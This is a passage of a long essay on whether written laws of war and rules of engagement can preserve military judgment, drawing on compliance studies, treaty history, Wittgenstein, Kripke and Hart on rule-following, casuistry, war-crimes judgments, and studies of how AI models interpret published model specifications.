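Compliance varied greatly by area of law. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians. Morrow's explanation is that soldiers can use gas only if their commanders supply it, whereas anyone with a rifle can kill a civilian. Aerial bombing, on which Morrow counts no ratified treaty, ranked fourth of his eight areas, ahead of the treatment of prisoners and the wounded, where the treaties are long and detailed. Whether a rule was in a treaty apparently mattered less than how many people could break it.

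In simple tables, states that had ratified a treaty behaved much like those that had not. A difference appeared once Morrow controlled for the area of law, the enemy's conduct and other factors. When both sides had ratified, they matched each other's behavior more closely, with responses 28 to 162 percent stronger than in other cases, and full compliance was somewhat more likely. An earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007), reports that democracies that ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification did not affect other governments' behavior.

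These findings conflict less than they seem to. Valentino and colleagues counted only the deliberate killing of civilians, the area where Morrow also found the worst record. Both studies also compare states that had accepted a treaty with states that had not, so neither tests what would happen if there were no written rules. A government that refuses to sign can still teach its soldiers the published rules, and a signatory can ignore them. If the text influences both groups, this comparison will miss the effect.

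Morrow thinks treaties work because each side learns from them what to expect of the other, and the threat of retaliation then keeps both in line. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, his review of Morrow's 2014 book, the law professor Adam Chilton repeats its starkest example. In the Second World War, about 4 percent of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57 percent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. The German army had the same obligations on paper toward both groups and treated them very differently, so the text alone cannot explain its conduct. Reciprocity may be part of the explanation, but Nazi racial ideology also separated the two fronts, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

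Chilton adds that the Geneva Conventions now have 196 parties, so ratification no longer distinguishes the governments that mean to comply from the rest. Ratification also becomes weaker evidence of a government's intentions as the decades pass, even if the treaty's text stays the same.

Written law may also restrain states through third parties. *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, which covers the same wars as Valentino and colleagues, finds that states killed fewer civilians when their allies and trading partners had ratified treaties against it. It proposes that this is because such partners are more likely to punish violations. If so, a treaty could restrain a government that does not care about its own signature, but only while its partners are willing to act.

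Bright lines may restrain armies better than standards do. *Tallying Collateral Damage*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that deliberate attacks on civilians have declined partly because the law plainly forbids them, and that collateral deaths have risen partly because the rules on them are less clear. The post calls its own measure crude, and its claim about deliberate attacks fits poorly with the null result of Valentino and colleagues. Another post on the blog, *New Statistics on Civilian Targeting*, points out that a newer dataset counts lawful collateral deaths together with deaths from indiscriminate attacks, which the law forbids. Until researchers separate the two, casualty figures can't show how well the standards work.

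Unlike these studies, *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), tried to examine what happens inside armies. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard reviewed earlier research and reanalyzed a survey of about 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones. They also questioned around a hundred current or former fighters in each of four countries (Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia), as well as ICRC staff who teach the law.

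People in every region accepted that war has limits, but they agreed less about specifics, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy. Fighters who knew the rules were not necessarily inclined to follow them, and some used their knowledge of the law to explain away violations they already had excuses for. Fighters everywhere also argued that the enemy's violations excused their own. The treaties do not accept that excuse, but the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that restraint depends on reciprocity in practice.

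The ICRC study offers one serious argument for writing restraint down. People who thought of restraint as law tolerated violations less than people who thought of it as morality. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard suggest that a fighter can convince himself that a killing was justified, but that this doesn't make it legal. A legal norm draws an "easily identifiable red line," while values are easier to stretch. Grief and anger can also distort what soldiers think is right.

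Still, the study's main recommendation is to train fighters, give them strict orders and punish disobedience. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard want written norms to reach soldiers through the chain of command, because knowing the law did not change conduct by itself. They also concede that behavior based on conviction lasts longer than behavior under constraint, a point the ICRC's 2018 study of soldiers' socialization emphasized more. The earlier study's evidence is limited because it recorded what fighters said they would do and did not observe them in combat. It also could not compare trained soldiers who had a written code with equally trained soldiers who had none.

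### How slowly the text changes

The first Hague conference met thirty-six years after the Lieber Code was issued. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 came forty-two years after the Hague Conventions of 1907, and Additional Protocol I followed twenty-eight years later. Governments have since agreed on treaties about particular weapons, but they have not revised the general rules of attack in forty-nine years.

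A government can be slow to revise even its own manual, which it can do without anyone else's agreement. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. When the Pentagon first published its Law of War Manual in 2015, it denied that customary law contained any such presumption. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix military targets with civilians. Legal scholars and members of Congress objected, and according to an article on Lawfare, a national security law site, their criticism was the main reason the Pentagon later revised the manual. Its general counsel promised a review in March 2022, and the revision came out in July 2023, eight years after the first edition and forty-six years after the protocol.

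*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, reports that commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Being a man of military age is not enough to overcome that presumption. But the manual sets no fixed standard of proof, and commanders may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and have taken feasible precautions. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, call "presumption" a misnomer. The revision changed the commander's starting assumption but left the commander to weigh the evidence. One of its examples of a feasible precaution is to recheck approved targets at reasonable intervals, so that commanders don't rely on an old list.

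Rules for autonomous weapons have been slower still. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its decisions require consensus, so in practice any of its 128 parties can block one. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed. By Thursday evening delegates had put the operative parts in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate." On Friday the text became a "framework protocol," which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning it read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions."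 Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions," and by half past three both were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument."

According to the legal news site Jurist, a group of government experts now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the text. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward," while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

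Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Russian argument has some force for standards such as "excessive", which applies to a drone as much as to a cannon, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a bright-line rule. In December 2026, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* called for such a rule, a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The same consensus process did produce the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them on the battlefield, perhaps because it was easier to give up a weapon that no army yet depended on.

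### What slowness protects

The procedure for changing a treaty makes a good rule hard to add, but also hard to remove. A government that wants to shoot its prisoners cannot get the Geneva Conventions amended in the middle of a war. Orders are much easier to change, and a written restraint that has become inconvenient can be lifted within hours. On May 2, 1982, during the Falklands War, a British submarine was trailing the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone in which Britain had said it would attack ships. The British cabinet changed the rules of engagement to allow an attack. The captain received the change at 1:30 in the afternoon and torpedoed the ship at about four. There were military reasons for the attack, and Morrow cites a legal opinion that it broke no treaty.

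Governments can also weaken the restraints in their national laws during wartime. In 1942 Japan passed the Enemy Airmen Act, which treated air raids on Japan as crimes punishable by death. On August 15, 1945, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender, officers in Fukuoka acted under that law and beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. The laws of war did not save the prisoners, but they remained in force despite the statute, and in 1948 an American military commission convicted twenty-five officers of murdering these and other prisoners. The laws of war gave the judges a standard that Japan could not rewrite. But the victors chose the cases, and nobody stood trial for the June 1945 raid in which American bombers destroyed 22 percent of Fukuoka's buildings.

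However, slow procedures protect only the wording. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard cite the philosopher Michael Walzer's account of Vietnam, where American rules of engagement nominally respected the distinction between combatants and civilians. In practice, the rules sorted civilians into loyal and disloyal, and the treaty text did not prevent this.

A treaty also doesn't protect the jobs of the staff who help an army follow it. The Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and issued formal instructions in December 2023. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the department had cut key staff working on civilian protection, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose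 and Allam, 2026) reports that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the defense secretary gutted the program. That doesn't prove the cuts caused the deaths, since the number killed also depends on where and how much the forces were fighting. Rose and Allam also report that the backlash may bring part of the program back.

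## Applying a written rule to a situation nobody foresaw

Most soldiers never read the treaties. They receive the law as rules of engagement, after several headquarters have reworked it. Carswell notes in the Red Cross's law journal that treaty law is hard to translate into such orders. The headquarters and the soldiers must also interpret a few important terms. In American practice the most important is "hostile intent," because a soldier may shoot someone who shows it even if that person has not yet attacked anyone.

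### From the standing rules to a soldier's card

American forces start from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which cover operations outside US territory. According to the law site Just Security, the Pentagon first issued them in 1994 and last updated them in 2005. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) explains that they were still the baseline in March 2026.

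Much of the text is secret, but the Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) gives the unclassified definition of hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that it has designated. Threatening force to impede a mission also counts. Soldiers at any level decide whether force is imminent by assessing all the facts and circumstances known at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." Applying the definition thus requires an assessment of imminence that the definition doesn't describe.

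Commanders can declare some enemy forces hostile. Soldiers may then attack members of such a force for belonging to it, without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent, unless those members are surrendering or are out of action through sickness or wounds. The declaration helps little when soldiers are using a thermal camera at night, because the camera shows what someone is doing but not which side they are on.

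The rules of engagement pass down through several commands. The defense secretary approves them, and the commander responsible for a region adds measures for that theater. A task force commander can add more, for example by restricting artillery fire at targets that nobody can observe. Commanders may tighten the rules in this way, but they cannot take away a unit's right to defend itself against hostile intent. Each level therefore still has to interpret what "hostile intent" means.

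| Level | What it supplies | What someone still has to decide about hostile intent |
|---|---|---|
| Standing national rules | A general definition | How near and how likely an attack must be |
| Theater orders | Declared enemies and measures for the region | Which local behavior suggests an attack |
| Task force orders | Limits on weapons and tactics | How far to warn or wait before firing |
| Soldier's card | A few short commands | Whether this person is a threat now |

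Four officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States drafted the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) for any country to use. Its model cards allow deadly force against "a hostile act or hostile intent" without defining either term. The handbook says that hostile intent requires both the capability and the intention to attack. Its examples include aiming a weapon, closing to within range, and preparing to lay naval mines, but it adds that there is "no checklist of indicators that will conclusively determine hostile intent." If soldiers have time, it advises them to call out, signal or fire a warning shot and watch the response. This might not help much beside the road, since a farmer and a bomb-layer might both run.

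The *Operational Law Handbook* acknowledges that a soldier in a crisis cannot stop to read a rules card, so it relies on principles absorbed in training. Instructors send a squad through a staged checkpoint, where role players start out calm, turn abusive, and may end by attacking with a knife or a gun. The handbook suggests teaching soldiers that an "immediate" threat of death or grievous injury justifies deadly force, although it notes that the rules do not specifically contain this test. Under the standing rules, however, "imminent" need not mean "immediate." Training that prepares a squad for an attacker with a knife would therefore teach it little about how to respond to a man burying a bomb for tomorrow's convoy.

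Allies also interpret "hostile intent" differently, even though they share the term. According to the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, states introduced rules on hostile intent to bridge the gap between the broad American idea of self-defense and narrower ones elsewhere. Gaston (2017) quotes an investigator who called US troops' use of hostile intent and self-defense "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties from 2011 to 2012. The narrower view common in Europe carries risks too, and a British soldier told Gaston that it meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags." The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) says that many soldiers, commanders and military lawyers go to war with an incomplete understanding of self-defense, partly because of imprecise definitions in the standing rules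 and later orders.

Still, people cope surprisingly well with defective texts. One sample message in the Sanremo guide replies to a commander who has requested a new rule, 20 D. Its opening paragraph authorizes "Rule 20C," but the list below gives 20 D as the new rule and 20 C as one already in force. Any staff officer would take "20C" for a misprint, because they would know the reply was meant to answer the request for 20 D. A program that acted on the opening paragraph alone would leave the rules in force unchanged.

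### The pupil who adds two

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how anyone gets from a rule to its next application. In section 185 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, quoted in Ginsborg, *Wittgenstein on Going On*), a pupil has learned to continue a number series when given the order "+2." He does it correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way.

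In Wittgenstein's example, everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits the teacher's rule, "+2," but it also fits a rule to add two up to 1000 and four after that. The teacher could explain that "+2" means taking the same step every time, but the pupil might understand "the same step" differently too. The explanation is another rule he has to interpret, and this is the rule-following regress. Wittgenstein writes in section 198 of the Philosophical Investigations that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets."

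In section 201, Wittgenstein presents a paradox that he immediately calls a misunderstanding. If any action can be interpreted as agreeing with a rule, it can also be interpreted as conflicting with it, so it makes no sense to speak of agreement or conflict. He writes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call following or breaking the rule in actual cases. He calls rule-following a custom in section 199 and a practice in section 202, where he adds that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it.

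The standing rules begin this regress by defining hostile intent in terms of imminence, and imminence in terms of all the known circumstances. Defining "circumstances" would extend the regress without ending it.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke made the problem sharper in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines an odd function, "quus," which matches addition on every sum this person has done:

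- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

The person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic objects that the person has always meant quus by "plus", so the answer should be 5. The skeptic doesn't question the person's memory or arithmetic. Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about the person should make it false.

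Kripke rejects all the candidates. The person may have learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the skeptic can say that "count" meant "quount," which differs from counting only for large heaps. The person is disposed to answer 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition shows what they will answer, not what they ought to answer. People also have no dispositions about numbers too long to take in.

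Kripke considers a machine that embodies addition. A real machine is finite and can break down, and calling one of its outputs a malfunction assumes that we already know what it was supposed to compute. Similarly, turning rules of engagement into software would determine what a weapon does, but people could still disagree about whether that was what the rules required.

### Two readings that fit every earlier night

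The same thing can happen in the constructed road example. Suppose two soldiers have learned the term "hostile intent" by standing watch at the base and reading the log, and their verdicts have always matched. One applies the term to anyone who digs beside the road between midnight and four. The other applies it to anyone preparing an attack, and treats digging as evidence of that only while nobody has another reason to dig there.

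| What the watch sees | "Digging there at night is hostile intent" | "Preparing an attack is hostile intent" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier nights: a person burying a bomb | Hostile | Hostile |
| Earlier nights: a person walking past | Not hostile | Not hostile |
| Tonight: a farmer opening an irrigation channel | Hostile | Not hostile |

Their sergeant has had no reason to correct either of them. A longer log would not have helped if everyone it recorded digging had been laying a bomb.

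The standing rules mention a threat of force and do not mention digging, so the soldier who goes by the digging is wrong. This is a point in favor of written definitions, but the soldiers' card may not include the definition. The example also mixes uncertainty about what the rule means with uncertainty about the facts. The watch doesn't know about the pumps that night, so even the soldier with the better reading might fire. Kripke's skeptic, by contrast, allows people all the relevant facts and still asks what they meant.

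In a cleaner version of the case, everyone knows that the man is burying a bomb. On all the earlier nights a convoy was an hour away, but tonight no vehicle is due before morning. One soldier has always taken "imminent" to mean that the attack will come soon, and another that it will come unless somebody stops it. They agreed about every earlier night but disagree about this one, even though they know the same facts. Under the standing rules, imminent need not mean immediate, which is consistent with both readings.

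Nobody uses quus, but real armies hold both broad and narrow views of self-defense, so an armed force can face this problem through ordinary ambiguity. Kripke's argument implies that past decisions alone cannot remove the ambiguity, however many a force has on file.

### What the replies mean for storage

In an answer he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke accepts that no fact about a single person settles what that person means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we may instead say that someone means plus by "plus" if their answers agree with those of the people around them in enough cases. A castaway isolated since birth has nobody to disagree with, so whatever seems right to him is right.

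If Kripke is right, a preserved card in a sealed box has no correct application until people start using it and checking one another. This is the strongest support in the debate for the view that judgment needs a living community. But the philosopher Simon Blackburn points out that a community's history is finite too. Everything an army agreed on last season fits both readings of "imminent." Blackburn also notes that if whatever seems right to the castaway is right, then whatever seems right to the whole group is right too.

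Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), deny that there is a skeptical problem to solve. They think that someone who concludes that no word means anything refutes himself, since he uses words to state the conclusion. For them, people show that they understand a rule by being able to use it. This takes regular action over time, but one person can have such a practice without a group.

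Baker and Hacker's account makes storage look easier. If they are right, a single officer who regularly worked through cases could keep a rule in use. Their account is also compatible with a later reader learning a lapsed rule from old manuals and examples, though it doesn't guarantee success.

McDowell, whose argument against moral codes came up earlier, thinks the paradox comes from wrongly assuming that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Anyone who assumes this must either keep interpreting forever or imagine a final interpretation that nobody could misread. McDowell thinks people can avoid both, because someone who follows a signpost is acting as they were trained to, and that training has brought them into a custom. Like Kripke, he thinks following a rule requires a community, but he sees no need to deny that there are facts about meaning.

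For an army, this would make better training more useful than longer definitions. A trained soldier can see an aimed rifle as a threat without consulting a definition, and the Army handbook's preference for staged scenarios over classroom teaching is consistent with this. But McDowell explains only how grasping a rule is possible, which doesn't guarantee that a given squad has learned a good custom.

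The philosopher Crispin Wright's view of intention gives some support to people who rely on written orders. He finds nothing mysterious in the idea that someone who intends to prosecute anybody who trespasses on their land already has an intention about strangers they have never met. The commander who wrote the card may likewise have intended to spare every farmer, including those who had not yet begun to work at night, but that intention helps soldiers only while they can still ask about it.

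### The settled core and the uncertain edge

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart starts from the observation that most uses of a rule cause no trouble. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether roller skates or an electric toy car count. Every such rule has a core of settled cases and an edge where whoever applies it must choose. Lawyers have canons for interpreting statutes, but Hart notes that these are themselves general rules in general words, so they can reduce the doubt but not remove it.

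Hart argues that rules are uncertain at the edges because lawmakers don't know every combination of facts that will arise and haven't fully decided what they want. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, nobody has settled how much quiet to give up for children's pleasure until somebody brings a toy car. A rigid rule would decide that question in advance, but "in the dark." Some legal systems therefore set a broad standard and leave a better-informed body to fill in the details, much as the Pentagon leaves theater commanders to adapt the standing rules.

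Hart gives killing as an example of conduct that suits a firm rule, because few other considerations outweigh the protection of life, and exceptions such as self-defense are few and fairly simple to identify. That is plausible in peacetime, but in war killing enemy fighters is often lawful, and "hostile intent" is part of the self-defense exception that Hart considers simple.

The core can also shrink without anyone noticing. Hart's plain cases are familiar ones that recur in similar contexts and on which people agree. For a season, a man digging by the road at 2 a.m. was a plain case at that base. The new electricity schedule made him a doubtful one, although the card stayed the same. Anyone can see that a toy car is an odd sort of vehicle and will stop to think, but the farmer looks exactly like the plain case, so the soldiers have no cue to think again.

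*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts a 1958 exchange in which Lon Fuller argued against Hart that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself, even in plain cases. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that citizens want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but keeping it out would not serve the purpose of a rule against vehicles in the park. Fuller's conclusion probably goes too far, since a driver who wants to cross the park needs only the sign to know that he may not. But the farmer is like Fuller's truck, because he fits the words of a rule against digging by the road at night but not its purpose.

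### Whether the profession has to keep fighting

Even if Kripke or McDowell is right that rules rest on shared practice, it doesn't follow that an army must keep making lethal decisions for its rules to retain their meaning.

The practice of using the term "hostile intent" has to continue, but people can use it without killing anyone. Squads apply it to role players at a staged checkpoint, and lawyers argue about it in multinational exercises. Exercises may preserve judgment less well than combat does, or better, because the instructor knows afterwards who was playing a bomb-layer. Only evidence about training could settle that question, not Wittgenstein's remarks on number series.

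It is also unclear which community has to agree. All English speakers share the word "threat," while "imminent" has a narrower use among lawyers. A platoon learns its own local signs of an attack, and the villagers know about the pumps. If agreement within the platoon is enough, nobody has to ask the villagers. But if the community includes the people the rule is supposed to protect, soldiers could all agree and still be misusing the term. The philosophical argument does not establish which group counts or how large it must be. Kripke's account requires more than one person and Baker and Hacker's requires only one, so a small school of instructors and lawyers would satisfy both.

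A larger difficulty is that agreement can fix what a word means without making the resulting decisions right. In Kripke's arithmetic example, the answer 125 is correct in two ways: it is the sum of 68 and 57, and it is what a person who means plus by "plus" should say. A community's agreement bears on what "plus" means but doesn't affect the sum. If a whole army came to apply "hostile intent" to any man digging at night, that might be what the term meant in its orders, but the farmer's death would be just as wrong.

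Gaston's investigator attributed the casualties to how US troops in general used the term, which suggests a shared habit more than individual mistakes. If so, continuous practice preserved a dangerous reading of it. An army that wants to preserve good judgment therefore needs continuity, agreement, and a way to find out when everyone in it is wrong.

### AI models that read the same rules differently

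Recent experiments have tested how far a written specification determines a machine's decisions. AI companies publish documents, sometimes called constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and use these documents in training. The documents concern chatbots, not lethal force, but like rules of engagement they use general language to govern situations their writers could not list.

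*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put models in scenarios where they had to trade one value against another. Part of the study checked whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. It was 5 to 13 times as common for all five to violate the specification in the scenarios where models' answers diverged most. Some of these scenarios exposed direct conflicts between the specification's principles. In others, the models gave very different answers that all complied, so the specification didn't help distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one.

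The same study then had three leading models judge whether answers complied with the specification. They reached only moderate agreement, and they disagreed because they interpreted the principles and the wording differently. This result bears most directly on whether practical wisdom can be stored in a specification, because every judge had the same specification and the same answers.

Differences of this kind can arise in a model before deployment. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave a gap, the people who rate a model's answers and the algorithms that train it have to settle the matter, with considerable discretion. A company that hired different raters could therefore get a different model from the same specification.

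*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested two remedies borrowed from courts and government agencies. The first uses prompts modeled on legal canons to tell a model how to interpret a rule. The second repeatedly rewrites rules to make them less ambiguous, as an agency does when it issues regulations under a vague statute. Both showed initial promise in making interpretation more consistent. Hart's point about canons still applies, since the model has to interpret the prompt too, but a modest improvement could be worth having when the alternative is a card that does not define its main term.

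These results don't show that machines read rules worse than people do. American and European soldiers have also worked from the same two words and reached different conclusions about when to shoot. Before issuing a card, an armed force could use the same method by giving the draft and a few hundred invented scenes to several officers and several models, then rewriting the lines they disagree on. That would probably catch the two readings of "imminent." It would be less likely to catch the problem in the farmer's case, because readers who know nothing about the pumps could all agree that he is laying a bomb.

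## Keeping judgment in cases instead of rules

Soldiers who cannot define "hostile intent" may still agree that a man lowering a shell into a hole in front of a moving convoy shows it. An armed force could therefore store its judgment as a file of decided cases, with the reasons for each verdict, and have soldiers compare new situations with old ones instead of deducing the answer from principles. Judges in common-law countries work partly in this way, and Catholic theologians used the method, called casuistry, on moral questions for centuries.

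### How casuistry works

The ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin revived casuistry in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They were reacting against moral philosophy modeled on geometry, which tries to derive verdicts from a few general principles. Spohn (1993) explains in *Notes on Moral Theology* that they thought practical wisdom was more like a physician's diagnosis, which compares a particular patient's symptoms with well-understood typical cases.

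The old casuists never wrote down their method, but Jonsen later reconstructed its steps, which Braunack-Mayer (2001) sets out in *Casuistry as bioethical method*. The reasoner decides what kind of problem this is, then lists the circumstances: who, what, when, where, why, how and by what means. The circumstances center on a maxim, a short rule for cases of this type, such as "persons have a right to take their own risks." Hard cases usually involve two conflicting maxims. In the roadside case, one would be that soldiers may stop an attack before it happens, and the other that they should spare a person whose purpose is in doubt.

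Next, the reasoner looks for a paradigm case, one with clear circumstances and a verdict almost anyone would accept. Jonsen (1991), in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, recommends lining up similar cases between the paradigm and the new one. Tallmon (2001), in *Casuistry*, gives Jonsen's example of withdrawing life support. The line starts with a patient who is dead by brain criteria, whom nobody has a duty to treat, and continues with patients in a persistent vegetative state and then patients with diminished mental capacity. People agree about the first case and disagree more about later ones, so a casuist's verdicts vary in certainty. According to Jonsen and Toulmin, maxims hold with certainty "only in the typical conditions."

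Jonsen and Toulmin's best-known evidence comes from a US commission on medical research in the 1970s, for which they both worked. Its eleven members mostly agreed about particular cases but disagreed whenever they discussed principles. If this holds generally, a record of verdicts could preserve agreement that a list of principles would lose. Braunack-Mayer objects that the commissioners were an unusually expert group, and that Jonsen and Toulmin reported only their own impressions of it. When she interviewed general practitioners in South Australia, she found that they reasoned from stories about earlier patients but often had no clear paradigm case to compare them with. A platoon with a stock of anecdotes about earlier nights could easily lack one too.

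### Pascal's attack

Casuistry had a bad name for three centuries, largely because of Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of finding a way to permit almost anything, including killing. A gentleman who had been insulted could permissibly kill by "directing the intention," which meant fixing his mind on defending his honor instead of on revenge. Another doctrine, probabilism, let people act on an opinion that one respected author supported, even if the opposite opinion had better support.

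Jonsen and Toulmin reply that Pascal exposed an abuse of casuistry, and that this abuse doesn't discredit careful case reasoning. The better casuists kept to general maxims and to paradigm cases that everyone accepted, and they read one another's work closely and criticized it.

This reply is fair, but it makes the method's reliability depend on the critics. With hundreds of nights on file, a commander who wants to fire can probably find one when someone approved a shot on weak evidence. Someone else has to know the file well enough to find a better comparison and be free to raise it.

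### Three judgments

War-crimes courts have produced the most carefully reasoned cases on lethal force. Three of them concern what a commander should have known or expected.

In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's German army retreated through northern Norway. Expecting Soviet troops to follow, Rendulic had the population evacuated and destroyed housing and transport across the region. The Soviets never pursued him in strength. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg, in the Hostages Trial, accepted that in hindsight the destruction might have been unnecessary. But it held that it had to judge the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic at the time, and that a faulty conclusion was not criminal if he had reached it by weighing the facts and possibilities. It acquitted him on this charge and convicted him on others.

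General Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. On June 1, 1993, two shells hit a football tournament in the suburb of Dobrinja, killing more than ten people and wounding about a hundred. Some of the roughly 200 people watching were soldiers. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. It found that even if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers, the expected harm to a crowd with many children would have been clearly excessive.

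The third case is about Croatian artillery fire on the town of Knin in August 1995. The trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 meters from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack, and in 2011 they convicted General Ante Gotovina. The next year the appeals judges found that the trial judges had not justified the 200-meter figure, and acquitted him by three votes to two. They also faulted the trial judges for ruling that shelling an apartment used by the Serb leader Milan Martić was disproportionate without concretely assessing the military advantage.

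Lawyers call the standard in such cases that of the "reasonable military commander," a phrase that a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor used in 2000. Under the Rendulic ruling, the standard is applied from the commander's point of view at the time. Galić requires the commander to make reasonable use of the information available, so one who chose not to look cannot plead ignorance. Gotovina shows the danger of replacing the assessment with a convenient number.

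The Rendulic ruling implies that a case file must record what the watch knew when it decided, as well as what it did and what the disposal team found in the morning. Otherwise, later readers will learn to judge decisions by how they happened to turn out.

The reasonable commander test, like the word "excessive," leaves the assessment to whoever applies it. The prosecutor's committee thought that reasonable commanders would agree in many cases of plainly disproportionate harm, but that those with different training and experience might disagree in close cases.

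### Comparing cases by computer

In the 1980s the computer scientist and lawyer Kevin Ashley built a program called HYPO that argued about trade secrets by citing precedents. Ashley described each lawsuit using thirteen "dimensions," factors that strengthen one side or the other. For example, the more outsiders the company suing had told its secret, the weaker its claim.

Given a new dispute, HYPO worked out which dimensions applied and retrieved past cases that shared some of them. It ranked one case above another if the first shared all the dimensions that the second shared with the dispute, plus at least one more. It then cited the best precedent for one side. Next, it argued for the other side, either distinguishing that precedent by pointing to a relevant difference or citing a closer case with the opposite result. Finally, it replied for the first side. HYPO assigned no fixed weights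 to the dimensions and left the decision to a person.

The same method works for the constructed case of the person digging by the road at 2 a.m. These are the features a program or a soldier might compare:

| Feature | Favors firing | Favors waiting | What the watch knows tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Placing an object in the hole | Digging only | Digging, with no object visible |
| Place | Site of earlier bombs | No history of bombs | Site of earlier bombs |
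| Innocent reason to be there | None known | A known one, such as irrigation | None known |
| Time until anyone is in danger | Minutes | Hours | Hours, since no vehicle is due before morning |
| Lesser measures | None available | Warning or inspection | A disposal team can come at first light |
| Bystanders | None | People close by | None visible |

Suppose the file contains two earlier nights. On the first, a man was digging at the same spot with a convoy ten minutes away, and the watch fired. On the second, a man was digging there with no vehicle due, and the watch waited until the disposal team could remove the bomb. Someone arguing for firing would cite the first night. Someone arguing against it would reply that a convoy was about to arrive then, and that the second night is the closer match because it shares the empty road as well as the digging. The file supports waiting, and the farmer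 survives, although nobody who compiled it had heard about the pumps.

This is an advantage over the rule that anyone digging there at night is a suspected bomb-layer, but it depends on the road being empty. If a convoy were ten minutes away, the first night would be the closest match, and the watch would fire on the farmer because the entry for an innocent reason would still read "none known." The watch may also know too little tonight to apply some precedents. The Galić judges listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the things that help show whether someone is a civilian, but the thermal camera shows little of these beyond activity.

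Another program went further and derived a principle from the cases. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson built it for health care, as J. N. Hooker and Tae Wan Kim describe in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018). In one case, a patient refuses a medicine that would bring a small benefit, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons scored each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Notifying scored 0, +1 and −2, while not notifying scored 0, −1 and +2. Ethicists judged that the system should not notify. From a set of such verdicts, the program learned that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause harm or a serious loss of benefit.

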